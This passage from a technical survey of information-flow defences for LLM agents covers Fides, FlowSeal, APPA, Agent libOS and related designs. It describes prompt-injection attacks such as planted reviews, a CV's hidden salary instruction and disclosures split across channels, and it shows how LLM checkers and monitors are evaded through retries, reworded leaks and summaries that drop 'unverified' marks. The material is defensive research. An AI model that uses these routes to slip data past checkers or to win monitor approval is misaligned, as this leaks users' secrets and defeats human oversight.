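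Anyone whose text reaches the quarantined model may be able to choose its answer. If that answer is one bit, they can only pick between the two courses of action the planner would take on "true" or "false", and cannot write a new instruction or name a new recipient. In another of the paper's examples, a user wants a room at a Paris hotel if its rating is above 4. Under a policy that accepts yes/no answers, a planted review could get that hotel an undeserved booking but could not redirect the booking to a different hotel.

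As with Zhou and Zhang's draft awaiting release, the harm from a wrong answer depends on the question. A wrong answer to "Does this email mention a meeting?" is fairly safe, but a wrong answer to "Has the supplier sent a valid invoice?" may release a payment. In the calendar task, the attacker also has more than one bit of influence over the result, because the event's details reach the calendar as free text. A stranger who gets a "true" may also choose the time and participants, unless the policy checks those arguments.

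### Twenty answers

Fides does not limit the total. When it combines two labels it joins their types, and yes/no joined with yes/no is still yes/no. A conversation that contains twenty such answers therefore has the same label as a conversation that contains one, although twenty answers can distinguish

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

cases. An agent that goes through 20 emails and asks whether to delete each one can end with any of that many results. If the planner shows the quarantined model all 20 emails each time, one planted message could influence every answer. Twenty bits are also enough to specify any four-letter name, since there are only 26⁴ = 456,976 of them. That attack is harder, because the planner would have to ask questions that pick out the letters, and the attacker does not choose the questions.

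*Trident* (2026), a later design, does set a total. An administrator gives each task an "influence budget" before it starts, and a monitoring program deducts log₂ of the number of values each answer could have taken. Asking whether a message contains an invoice uses 1 bit, and asking which of three known vendors sent it uses another 1.58. The sum of 2.58 bits matches the 2 × 3 = 6 possible pairs of answers. One bit comes off a separate budget each time the planner learns whether a query or tool call succeeded, because planted text might also send a signal by making a query fail. The budgets limit how many outcomes an attacker can choose among, but not how harmful each one is.

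### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. The attacks planted instructions in the data that the agent's tools returned. The researchers assumed the attacker knew which tools the agent had, and they marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it.

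With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a simple agent and 21 against Fides. With the checks on, the researchers counted no successes against either, though under AgentDojo's own scoring three attacks still succeeded against Fides. The researchers reviewed the cases where they disagreed with that scoring and excluded calls that the policy had blocked, actions that it permitted, and attacks that changed only the wording of a reply, such as making it praise a tourist site. The zero therefore means that no attack got past the policy, but it is weak evidence that the text users received was honest.

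The checks had a large cost. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, averaged over the four environments.

| Agent | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, no checks | 84 | 84 |
| Simple agent with checks | 42 | 44 |
| Fides with checks | 50 | 61 |

Fides recovers some of the task completion lost to the checks, and recovers more with o1, a reasoning model that used the variables more skilfully. The exception was travel, where Fides with GPT-4o completed 41 percent of the tasks, compared with 73 percent for the simple agent with checks. This was because many travel tools could run safely in an untrusted conversation, so hiding the data only hindered the agent.

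The experiment did not test the one-bit exemption. Costa and colleagues left out constrained decoding because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it. Yet over 40 percent of the banking and Slack tasks required the agent to base its actions on what the data contained, which is the situation the exemption is for. The absence of successful attacks is good evidence for the labels and checks, but the experiment did not measure how often an attacker could get the yes/no answer they wanted, or how much harm that would do.

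The policy also does little to check whether an action is sensible. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without reading the transaction's description. The policy allowed this because amounts and dates were trusted fields.

Kolluri and colleagues later measured how many approvals people would have to give. With the o3-mini model, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals over the tasks it completed, while Fides, which asked only when a call failed its policy, needed about 19. Their agent, Prudentia, runs on top of Fides and gives the planner information about labels and policies in advance, so that the planner can work around them. Without human help, Prudentia completed 59 percent of the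 tasks and Fides completed 50 percent.

Prudentia also lets the planner ask the user to endorse a hidden text. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. This exempts far more than one bit, because the whole email becomes trusted, including any instruction that the user overlooked. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar option to declassify data in bulk, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. No attack succeeded in their AgentDojo tests, but they assumed that the person reviewing calls would stop the harmful ones.

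### Why the guarantee is explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues show that the labels and checks can enforce a confidentiality property called explicit secrecy. Enforcing it stops an agent from copying secrets into a public place, but an observer may still be able to infer secrets from which actions the agent took.

To state the property, take two starting states, *d₁* and *d₂*, that have the same public data but different secrets. Let *g₁* be the combined effect of the tool calls that the agent makes when it starts from *d₁*. Explicit secrecy requires

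*g₁(d₁)* and *g₁(d₂)* to agree on all public data

The same calls run on both states. Noninterference would compare what the agent really does in each case. If *g₂* is the effect of the calls it makes from *d₂*, noninterference requires

*g₁(d₁)* and *g₂(d₂)* to agree on all public data

Suppose an assistant reads a confidential sales figure and refreshes a public status page only if the figure is above 50. With sales of 70, the agent refreshes the page. Running the same refresh with sales of 40 would have the same public effect, so explicit secrecy holds. But the agent would not have refreshed the page with sales of 40, so anyone watching the page can tell whether sales are above 50. Because the refresh tool takes no arguments, a policy that checks only whether each argument's recipients may read it does not prevent this leak.

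Full noninterference would stop this leak but make the agent barely usable, so Costa and colleagues accept the weaker property, which earlier tools for tracking leaks in phone apps and browsers also provided. Their model also leaves out timing and network packet size.

*SPA* (2026) closes some of this gap by having the agent write its plan first. A checker goes through the plan and keeps an additional label for the current branch. If a step runs only when a secret condition is true, the step takes on the secret's label even if the secret never appears in its arguments. The quarantined model's answers keep the labels of everything that went into them, so attackers cannot use it to remove the labels from their text. However, *Twin Agent* points out that planning first works poorly for long jobs such as software engineering, because the agent has to keep revising its strategy in response to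 what it finds.

### What Fides still trusts

The guarantee assumes that the labels are right. Fides can infer from an email's sender and recipients who may read it, but somebody has to decide which sources count as trusted. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted after an off-the-shelf detector finds no prompt injection, and they warn that this can weaken the guarantee. The detector would then be an exempt component with far more power than one that can pass on only a yes/no answer, since one mistake would admit a whole document as trusted.

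Fides also depends on correct policies and on correct code for joining labels, hiding data and enforcing output formats. It treats the user's messages, the system message and the tool descriptions as trusted. If an attacker inserts an instruction into a tool description, the planner receives it with a trusted label. Kolluri and colleagues place such attacks outside the scope of both Fides and Prudentia. The planning model is also trusted, though it can misunderstand a request even without an attack.

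If the policy sends a blocked call to a person for approval, that person is also part of the trusted computing base. The labels can show the reviewer where the data came from and who else could read it if the call went through, but the reviewer can still click through without thinking, as SIGMA's users did.

### The 2026 versions

Microsoft has since added Fides to two developer products as an experimental feature. One of them, GitHub Copilot CLI, is a coding agent that runs in a terminal. It keeps one label for the whole conversation and updates it after every tool result. Developers have to switch the feature on, and according to Microsoft it enforces policies only for selected tools from GitHub's own server. The server labels files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. An agent that has read both may not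 post publicly, which blocks a known attack in which a stranger uses a public issue to ask the agent for private code. However, because the server labels content by repository, it labels a stranger's bug report as trusted if an employee pastes it into a private repository.

The company also published a sample policy for sending messages to a channel in Teams, its workplace chat program. Stripped of its syntax, it reads:

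```
if the conversation is trusted:                     allow
else if every channel member may read the message:  allow
else:                                               ask a person
```

The first line is the exemption. In a trusted conversation, the agent may declassify data to people who had no right to it without anyone's approval. Limiting the exemption to trusted conversations stops a prompt injection from causing the release, but the agent can still release data by mistake. If Alex's assistant treated mail from colleagues as trusted and worked under this policy, it could send Priya's sales figures to a channel that includes Marco. In an untrusted conversation, the policy would at least produce a prompt listing the users who would gain access.

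The tool servers themselves can supply such policies through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. This is convenient because the people who built a tool know what it does, but a careless or hostile server could supply a policy that always allows the call.

Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes a Python version of Fides. By default it hides untrusted results and blocks calls that violate a policy. Developers can instead let a user override each block, and they can list tools that may run even in an untrusted conversation. Microsoft's documentation gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports. A malicious report contains instructions to read a file of passwords and publish it as a comment. The agent may read the file, but doing so makes the conversation private, and the comment tool can run only in public conversations.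 The software therefore blocks the comment, or asks the user about it if the developer has enabled overrides.

This documentation does not include the one-bit exemption. The framework labels every answer from the quarantined model as untrusted, whatever its format, and Microsoft lists constrained decoding as a future direction. For now, the exceptions are the listed tools and the person who approves.

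The defaults also leave confidentiality unprotected when a developer forgets to label a tool. The framework treats the tool's results as untrusted, the strictest integrity label, and public, the loosest confidentiality label, so secrets in them could go anywhere. The documentation describes this as failing closed, which is true only for integrity.

A further research version, *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), addresses the command line, where an agent can start programs whose effects nobody can predict from the text of the command. Flowsh runs each command in isolation, records which files and websites it reads, and holds back its changes to files until their labels have been checked. Compared with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval of everything it could not prove safe, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office work and 22.5 times fewer on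 a set of programming tasks. Its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower on the office work and 9.7 points lower on the programming tasks. A person still decides on the calls that need approval.

### Dropping labels when a source had little influence

Fides assumes that everything in a prompt may have shaped the answer, while other designs try to identify which parts did. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, consider an agent that looks up how to install a program and finds the same command in trusted documents and on an untrusted web page. Under Fides's assumption, the web page makes the answer untrusted, although the agent could have answered from the trusted documents alone.

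Their system first runs the model on all the documents. It then tests how well the model would have predicted the same answer from only the documents with a looser label. It measures this with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step. If removing the web page raises perplexity from 2.0 to 2.1, and the designer has set the tolerance at 0.2, the system treats the page as unnecessary.

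The system then runs the model again without the web page and returns only the new answer, with the looser label. This second run makes the design safe because the page's text cannot enter an answer produced without it, even if the analysis was wrong or the page manipulated it. The label is an ordinary join of the labels on the inputs the model had. The page can still have a small influence, because it helped shape the first answer and so may have affected whether the system dropped the page. With only two labels, that decision carries at most one bit. In the experiments, the method found exactly the right label in at least 75 percent of cases on every dataset.

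Without the second run, the analysis becomes the exempt component. The system accepts an answer that the untrusted text may have shaped if a measurement shows that the influence was small or a judge decides that it was harmless. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes replacing yes-or-no labels with "soft" ones that record how much information an output carries about each source. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) gives each taint label a confidence score between 0 and 1. With either kind of label, somebody has to choose a cut-off, and an attacker can try to stay just below it.

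The most developed measurement comes from Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*. A language model represents words as lists of numbers. GIF estimates how far the model's probabilities for the next word would move if small random changes were made to the numbers for one passage. Its score for the passage is

½ Σ log(1 + τ*sᵢ*)

where τ is the size of the random changes and each *sᵢ* measures how strongly the probabilities respond in one direction. In their example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. GIF attributes 82 bits of the recommendation to the planted instruction and 27 to the employer's hiring criteria.

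The yes/no format in Fides limits the flow to one bit whatever the attacker writes, whereas a GIF score estimates the flow in bits for one particular text. Štorek and colleagues have a computer-checked proof that the score does not understate the flow, apart from an error that becomes negligible as τ approaches zero. The proof covers only much smaller changes than replacing whole sentences, which an attacker is free to do. Štorek and colleagues also state that the proof does not verify any deployed model.

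GIF picks out the most influential passages, and another language model, the judge, reads them and answers "allow" or "deny". Both steps are exempt, since a poor score can hide the important passage from the judge, and the judge can misread what it sees. The researchers tested the scores on their own by measuring how often a run that broke the policy scored higher than a harmless one; guessing would give 50 percent. At the most generous setting, GIF reached 91 percent on AgentDojo's prompt injections but only 75 percent on a benchmark of privacy leaks. Both tests relied on knowing in advance which words were planted or private, which a deployed system would have to identify itself.

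## FlowSeal: a language model that decides what may be released

A label can show that a message came from a conversation containing a secret, but not whether the message reveals the secret. Fides avoids part of this problem by restricting some answers to a fixed format. But most of what an assistant sends to other people is free text. FlowSeal, a design from September 2026, uses a language model to decide whether that text may be released. Researchers at the University of California present it in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*.

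In one test scenario, an agent working for Jane holds three records about Mark's depression and anxiety. Mark's ex-wife, Emily, wants the records, but Mark has not agreed to share them. Earlier defences wrote privacy rules into the agent's own prompt. The strictest came from SPR, a project that improved attack and defence prompts by testing them against each other. One of its prompts made the agent follow a fixed procedure when a request for information arrived. The agent had to check the sender, ask the owner and wait for consent.

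That procedure starts only if the agent recognises a request for information. The FlowSeal researchers devised three attacks that keep it from doing so, none of which needs a prompt injection. An attacker can present a disclosure as ordinary teamwork, infer facts from what the agent leaves unchanged, or split one task across two channels.

### Code stops the message and a model judges it

FlowSeal moves the check into code that runs whenever the agent tries to write or share anything. Beforehand, the owner or an automatic process registers each sensitive record with its text, its owner and the people who may receive it. For each outgoing message, the code then works through these steps:

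```
recipient is on the trusted list:              send
recipient is on the blocked list:              block
recipient may receive every tainted record:    send
otherwise, ask the checker
    SAFE:                                      send
    BLOCKED:                                   return to the agent
```

The checker is a separate call to a language model. It receives the tainted records that the recipient may not see and the exact text the agent is about to send, and it answers with one word. Its instructions are to block any text that reveals, confirms, denies, paraphrases or summarises a record. Denials matter because if an agent corrected wrong guesses but refused to discuss right ones, a refusal would reveal that the guess was right.

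FlowSeal treats every registered record as tainted from the start, whether or not the agent has read it. When Emily asks only for general advice on supporting Mark, and the agent replies with the names of community groups, the reply still goes to the checker model. For recipients on neither list, the labels therefore have little effect, and the model decides whether to release nearly every message.

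The agent also gets its own guidance and tools. It can list the protected records, ask the owner for consent, or submit a draft to the checker before trying to send it.

### A theorem with an "unless" clause

The release rule permits a write of content *c* to destination *d* only if

ℓ(*c*) ⊑ ℓ(*d*)  or  declassify(*c*, *d*) = SAFE

Here ℓ gives the label and *declassify* is the checker. Outside destinations have the lowest label, protected records the highest, and the agent's working memory a label in between. Anything the agent derives from a record has at least the middle label, so the first condition fails for every outside destination.

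The researchers prove that no sequence of actions by the agent can write content derived from a protected record to an outside destination, unless the checker wrongly answers SAFE. The proof is short. Every write passes through the rule, the first condition fails, and only the second can let the text out. In terms of probability,

P(leak) ≤ P(at least one wrong SAFE)

The theorem gives no value for its right-hand side, so it would also hold for a "checker" that was a single line of code always answering SAFE. McLean similarly objected that an insecure machine could satisfy the Basic Security Theorem. FlowSeal's theorem does help an auditor by locating all the remaining risk in one component with two inputs and a one-word output. But it holds only if the owner has registered the sensitive facts and every message passes through the code.

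### Leaks and completed tasks

The researchers ran 105 SPR scenarios three times each and adapted 378 scenarios from PrivacyLens and 571 from ConVerse, two other privacy benchmarks. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 for the agent and DeepSeek-R1 to judge what had leaked. The table shows the percentage of sensitive items leaked under each new attack and the percentage of harmless tasks completed. SPR's first prompt was an instruction to the agent to verify consent.

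| | SPR's first prompt | SPR's fixed procedure | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure presented as teamwork | 31.8 | 52.2 | 0.5 |
| Facts inferred from what stays unchanged | 54.7 | 75.6 | 2.3 |
| Task split across two channels | 13.3 | 43.8 | 2.2 |
| Harmless tasks completed | 75.9 | 44.7 | 72.4 |

SPR's first prompt had the best task completion of the five defences compared with FlowSeal. With 315 runs of each, its 3.5-point lead could easily be chance. FlowSeal leaked at most 0.3 percent of items under SPR's own attacks, 0.5 percent in the PrivacyLens scenarios and 3.3 percent in the ConVerse scenarios. When GPT-4.1-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced the original agent model, FlowSeal still leaked less than 2 percent under the teamwork attack, while the fixed procedure leaked about 60 percent.

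One of the ConVerse leaks involved a health detail that nobody had registered, so the checker had no record to compare it with. More often, the checker missed a sensitive fact because the agent had reworded it or placed it inside a longer sentence. In a small trial on real Gmail and Notion accounts, FlowSeal leaked nothing and a rival defence leaked 34.7 percent of the items. The trial counted only facts that appeared word for word, which weakens this result because reworded leaks would have been missed.

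The harmless tasks were also fairly easy for a system of this kind, because none required private information. In a separate test with legitimate requests and an owner who consented whenever asked, FlowSeal delivered 32.7 percent of the requested items, compared with 61.0 to 85.6 percent for four prompt-based defences. The researchers attribute this to the agent asking for consent less often, but that is only part of the explanation, because it made roughly a quarter fewer consent requests than the others while its success rate was lower by about half or more. This would be a serious drawback for a user who wanted an assistant to share things on request, and the 72.4 percent figure does not include it.

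To see what the checker itself contributed, the researchers replaced it with fixed answers and repeated the teamwork attack and the harmless tasks.

| Checker | Items leaked (%) | Harmless tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always BLOCKED | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| FlowSeal's model | 0.5 | 72.4 |
| Always SAFE | 24.9 | 79.4 |

Compared with letting everything through, using the model's judgement prevented about 98 percent of the leakage and lowered task completion by 7 points. It also made the agent usable, which blocking everything did not. The zero in the first row comes partly from the benchmark, where every recipient is unknown and the owner ignores requests for consent. The 1.3 percent in the same row is odd, because under the theorem a checker that never answers SAFE should leak nothing. Either the judging model made mistakes or some information got out by a route the theorem does not cover,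 and either problem could also affect the other small percentages.

### How isolated the checker is

The researchers stress that the checker is isolated from the agent's conversation, so Emily cannot plead with it, invent an emergency or persuade the agent to skip it. This is an advantage over a rule in the agent's prompt, and the ablation supports it. When the researchers switched off the intercepting code, the leak rate under the teamwork attack rose to 28.4 percent.

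But Emily has helped to shape the text that the checker reads. Her requests influence which facts the agent includes, how it words them and how it divides them among messages. The checker sees one proposed message at a time, and the researchers acknowledge that someone could spread a fact over several messages that each look harmless. FlowSeal therefore fails the test of robust declassification, as would any system that lets a stranger ask for a free-text reply.

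If the agent quotes Emily, her words enter the checker's prompt and could include instructions to the checker. The protected record is also an input to the checker, and it may be an email written by someone else. FlowSeal's threat model excludes prompt injection, on the grounds that newer models resist it better and other tools can filter it. The measured leak rates therefore don't cover attackers who use prompt injection.

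Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that no filter of this kind can give a guarantee. If a model distinguishes instructions from untrusted text only by their content, an attacker can imitate whatever features it relies on. They conclude that ordinary code must authorise actions. Their argument shows only that the chance of failure is above zero, so a chance of one in a billion would be consistent with their theorem. Relying on ordinary code would also leave FlowSeal's original problem unsolved, because such code cannot tell whether a paragraph hints at a diagnosis.

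FlowSeal's own experiments suggest that the miss rate depends on what the agent sends. The researchers call the agent's guidance "not security-critical", but when they removed it, the leak rate under the teamwork attack rose from 0.5 to 8.8 percent. With the guidance in place, 24.9 percent of the items got out when the checker approved everything, so the real checker missed roughly

0.5 / 24.9 ≈ 2 percent

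of them. No such figure exists for an agent without the guidance. If it tried to disclose as much as the agent under SPR's fixed procedure, which leaked 52.2 percent, the checker missed about

8.8 / 52.2 ≈ 17 percent

These estimates are crude because the agents also behaved differently in other ways, but they suggest that a cooperative agent makes the checker's job much easier. An attacker aims to make the agent less cooperative.

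Retries add to the risk. After a block, the agent rewrites the message and submits it again. If each attempt had an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly passing, five attempts would have a chance of

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 percent

The true figure may be lower because an honest rewrite removes the secret, but the loop also favours wording that the checker fails to recognise. In one recorded run, the agent submitted a vague rewrite as a draft and the checker returned SAFE. When the agent then tried to post it, the same checker returned BLOCKED. The second verdict prevented a leak, but the disagreement shows that a single SAFE verdict is weak evidence.

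Other studies give similar error rates for models that look for leaks after the fact. In *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark of leaks between cooperating agents, a model checked 1,000 text segments. It missed 7.4 percent of the leaks, including some paraphrased medical facts, and flagged 4.8 percent of the harmless segments. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), a model agreed with human annotators on 46 of 50 tasks, which the researchers credit largely to clear written rules about what was private. Neither model faced an attacker trying to get a message past it.

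### A model that can only object

*Agent libOS* starts from the opposite position on what a model may decide. Its labels never loosen because a model finds a text harmless. Data goes out only under this rule:

```
(recipient is cleared for the data's labels
   or a person has approved this exact release)
and the data's integrity is high enough for the action
```

The approval covers one payload, one recipient and one use, and it expires at a deadline. If the agent changes a word afterwards, the approval no longer matches. Consent in FlowSeal is broader. It marks the recipient as trusted for the records in question, so it also covers later messages about them.

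A language model has a small, optional part in *Agent libOS*. Code can automatically approve certain low-risk operations, such as reading a file or comparing two versions, if every other condition holds. The model examines the request and returns findings in a fixed format that has no field for "allow". A finding can cancel the automatic approval or send the request to a person. The model also can't permanently refuse the request, so a false alarm takes up somebody's time but doesn't end the task.

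A wrong SAFE verdict in FlowSeal releases a secret, but when the model in *Agent libOS* overlooks a danger, the decision is the same as it would have been without the model. An attacker who fools the *Agent libOS* model removes an extra safeguard but gains no permission.

There is also a logical reason to trust objections more than approvals. The checker can justify BLOCKED by finding one way the text reveals a record, whereas SAFE is correct only if no such way exists. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, prove a related result about auditing a model that holds a secret. An auditor who is given a prompt that makes the model leak can quickly confirm the leak by running the prompt. Certifying that no prompt in a large set causes a leak is co-NP-complete in general, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

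Feng and Stiller also measured how often testing a sample of prompts misses a leak. They took 30 cases in which a model leaked its secret in response to at least one of 4,096 prompts. A random sample of 256 prompts would, on average, have revealed no leak in 41 percent of the cases. If only one of the 4,096 prompts causes a leak, a sample of that size misses it 15 times out of 16. A benchmark of FlowSeal's checker likewise covers only a sample of the messages that people might get an agent to write.

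A model that can only object requires more human attention than one that can also permit releases. Suppose 1,000 outgoing messages come from conversations that contain protected records, and 50 of the messages reveal protected information. A checker with the error rates from *AgentLeak* and the power to permit releases would let through about 4 of the 50 and wrongly block about 46 harmless messages, without anyone having to read them. If only a person can approve a release, someone has to read all 1,000, and the number of leaks depends on how carefully they read. If nobody responds, no message goes out, as in FlowSeal's test with a checker that always blocks.

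The evaluation of *Agent libOS* does not measure this drawback. In 33 scripted tasks with 119 effects in total, the system allowed no unauthorised effects and denied no permitted ones. Because the tasks were scripted, they did not test human fatigue or unexpected requests.

### Exceptions that someone registers in advance

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) places the agent's model outside the trusted computing base and allows only exceptions that the system's operators have registered. One kind is a sanitizer, a deterministic program that removes secrets from data. Another is an authority, which can approve a single call that the labels would forbid. Every authority has a written mandate that limits which recipients and exceptions it may approve. Its approval does not change the labels, so the next forbidden call needs a new approval.

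An authority in APPA can be a person, a fixed rule or a language model like FlowSeal's judge, but APPA limits the damage from a wrong answer. Its guarantee also has an exception. An attacker who controls everything the agent reads can't get a forbidden call through unless an authority's mandate allows it to approve the call. If a model's mandate covers only recipients inside Jane's clinic, an attacker who tricks the model still can't get Mark's diagnosis sent to Emily. Within its mandate, the model can be wrong as often as FlowSeal's checker, and Kravchenko and colleagues list such errors among APPA's limitations.

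APPA also checks a call before it runs, using the label the data will have afterwards. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one step. The conversation's label is still public when the agent makes the call, so a check of the current label would allow the email.

Strict rules like these tend to leave an agent stuck, and much of APPA deals with helping it continue. When the system blocks a call, it searches the registered exceptions for a way to make the call acceptable and reports it to the agent. An agent can also read untrusted material in a temporary branch of the conversation, which returns only a short form with fixed fields.

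On 20 simulated office workflows, agents under APPA completed 88 to 90 percent of their tasks, depending on the model. Agents without enforcement completed 90 to 92.5 percent, but 30 to 39.5 percent of the attacks on them succeeded. For one model, removing the suggested routes cut completion from 88 to 35 percent, and removing the branches cut it to 56.5 percent. On a second benchmark, built around attacks on agents, agents under APPA completed 64 to 77 percent of their tasks.

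Kravchenko and colleagues saw no successful attack in 1,320 protected runs. If the runs were independent, the true success rate of attacks would be below about 0.23 percent with 95 percent confidence. But the runs reused 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 independent runs would be. The results are also for the whole system, so they do not show how often a model acting as an authority gives a wrong approval.

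Someone has to write the mandates and accurately describe what each tool reads and sends. FlowSeal needs less preparation, because the owner registers the records and the model determines the rest. Where a release has a simple form, the preparation can remove the model's discretion entirely. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a model may propose a value from untrusted text, but trusted code must check it before it can influence an action. The code accepts only narrow types, such as a file path or a time interval, and each accepted value can fill only one field. In 400 coding episodes, no unauthorised action got through and the agent safely completed 231 tasks.

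### Choosing from a prepared list

Messages between people rarely fit a fixed field such as a file path. In *MNC*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) try a compromise in which the application prepares several disclosures for each kind of request. If a coordinator needs to schedule a meeting, the options might be the user's full calendar with reasons, a redacted summary, or one free time slot. The software discards options that break the rules or fail to answer the request, then sends the remaining one with the lowest estimated risk. A learned model may estimate that risk, but a bad estimate can only make the software send a different option that also follows the rules.

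The disclosure also carries code-enforced limits on who may forward, store or read it later. FlowSeal's checker has no influence over a message after its release. Xu and colleagues compared their system with a declassifier that released the same text without such limits. The declassifier failed to stop 99.9 percent of the forbidden later uses, compared with 0.4 percent for their system.

FlowSeal's effect on task completion depended on whether a safe disclosure existed. In 600 runs of a benchmark in which agents negotiate with private information, FlowSeal succeeded in 57 percent and a declassifier that rewrote messages succeeded in 33 percent. In another 400 cases, many tasks required some of the private evidence. The rewriting declassifier completed 75 percent of these 400 cases and FlowSeal completed 68 percent, but the declassifier exposed forbidden information in 19 percent, compared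 with 4 percent for FlowSeal. When none of the prepared options will do, FlowSeal has to pass the work to a trusted broker, ask the user or give up.

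## Summarising models that lose track of where a claim came from

FlowSeal's checker decides whether a text may leave. A summarising model isn't assigned that decision, but it can have the same effect. If the surrounding software treats a summary as a new text without a history, the restrictions on the original don't carry over, and the summariser becomes an exempt component even though nobody chose to exempt it.

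Agents with long-term memory use summarisers to condense finished tasks into short notes, since the model cannot reread everything it has seen. A monitor may work from a summary when a transcript is very long. Companies studying how people use their AI may let staff read summaries of private conversations instead of the originals. People and programs tend to treat a summary as safer than its source, whether it turns a stranger's suggestion into a note in the agent's own memory or an intimate conversation into a line in a usage report.

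A summary can lose its source's label, and it can also be false or slanted. Code can prevent the loss by copying the label from source to summary, regardless of the wording. But code cannot generally detect a false or slanted summary, which can still mislead readers even if its label is correct.

### Semantic laundering

Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, define the loss of labels precisely. Let T(*t*) be the set of restrictions attached to a text *t*, and let φ be a rewrite by a language model, such as a summary or a translation. Semantic laundering occurs when

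T(φ(*t*)) ⊂ T(*t*)

which means that the rewritten text carries strictly fewer restrictions than the original although the meaning survives. In their example, a company is developing a secret product called Titan under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and a log entry passes through two rewrites. The labels depend on whether the software searches for the protected name or keeps track of the source.

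| Text | Label from searching for "Titan" | Label from tracking the source |
|---|---|---|
| "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication" | NDA: Titan | NDA: Titan |
| "Resolved authentication issue in flagship project" | none | NDA: Titan |
| "Improved login security" | none | NDA: Titan |

The last sentence may well be harmless enough for a customer newsletter. If a manager reads it and decides to release it, that is declassification, whereas laundering releases it without anyone deciding to.

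The right-hand column follows the strict rule that every summary inherits the labels of all its sources, which is Denning's join applied to rewriting. Wu and Gong prove that a label assigned this way may overstate the true restrictions but never understates them, because rewriting a text doesn't change its origin. The proof covers only texts whose creation the software monitors. If an employee reads the Titan log and types a message from memory, that message has no label.

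Wu and Gong tested their system on 200 invented office scenarios. It scored 0.95 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The score fell to 0.53 when they stopped passing labels between agents. The models could not be relied on to avoid violations by themselves, as eight leading models, each told only about its own department, had violation rates of 14 to 98 percent.

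### How the word "unverified" disappears

Titan's label restricts who may read a text. A note that a claim is unchecked is a kind of integrity label, and it can be lost in the same way. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) studies what happens when an agent makes an unverified claim that an action is authorised and a later monitor has to approve or refuse the action.

Hu wrote 16 routine actions and 40 risky ones that would be acceptable with real authorisation, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard. Eleven monitors saw each action with each of four notes. The first note made no claim about authorisation. The second attributed a claim of authorisation to the planning agent and marked it "unverified". The third simply stated that the action was authorised, and the fourth marked the claim as verified. The table gives the percentage of risky actions approved, for five of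 the monitors.

| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Bare claim | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3 | 5.2 | 60.1 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1 | 8.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0 | 48.0 | 99.5 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5 | 6.0 | 98.5 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 100 |

The first four monitors approved unmarked claims almost as often as verified ones, so dropping the word "unverified" from a claim helped it get approved almost as much as verifying it would have. The mark had no effect on Qwen2.5-3B and little effect on several other small models.

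The bare note omits the "unverified" mark, but it also omits that the claim came from the planner. Hu therefore tested the attribution without the mark, labelling the claim "requester-reported". Qwen2.5-14B then approved 87 percent of the risky actions, compared with 16 percent with "unverified" in the same test. For Llama-3.1-8B, the attribution worked almost as well as the mark.

Summarising can remove the mark that a claim is unverified, even without an attacker. Hu passed claims marked as unverified through five summarisers and five memory compressors, which shorten notes for storage. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then judged whether a reader of the output would know that the claim was unverified. The summarisers lost this status in 10 to 13 percent of 60 outputs, depending on the judge, and the smallest model accounted for most of the losses. The compressors lost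 it far more often, in 36 percent of notes at best and 90 percent at worst. Llama-3.1-8B lost it in none of its 12 summaries but in 90 percent of its 50 memory notes, which suggests that the pressure to shorten matters more than the choice of model.

Hu then ran the whole chain of summariser, compressor and monitor. Three monitors approved between 0 and 5 percent of the risky actions when the mark was intact, and 57 to 81 percent after the chain. However, the same monitors also rejected 47 to 100 percent of the safe requests when the mark was intact, and none after the chain. The mark made them more likely to reject requests in general, but did not help them tell risky requests from routine ones.

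Laundering in the strict sense explains only part of this rise. Of the 40 notes about risky actions, 15 lost the unverified status, and 11 of those also lost the claim of authorisation. The chain also made the notes shorter and more assertive. A warning can become less effective even when its wording survives. When Hu used a better summariser that kept the caveat's wording 98 percent of the time, two monitors still approved 43 and 48 percent of the risky actions. Its summaries typically opened by stating that the action was authorised and left the caveat to the end.

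Repairs that stay within the text gave mixed results. Telling the monitors to accept only verified authorisation solved the problem for two Qwen models, made it worse for a smaller one, and led Llama-3.1-8B to refuse many legitimate requests. Hu also tried putting the status in a structured JSON field. One summariser kept the field at least 85 percent of the time, but another kept it only 10 percent, although it had preserved the same warning perfectly in prose. A field inside the prompt is still text that the model can rewrite. Hu concludes that the status should be passed separately from the text, attached to the claim, and that the monitor should read it from there.

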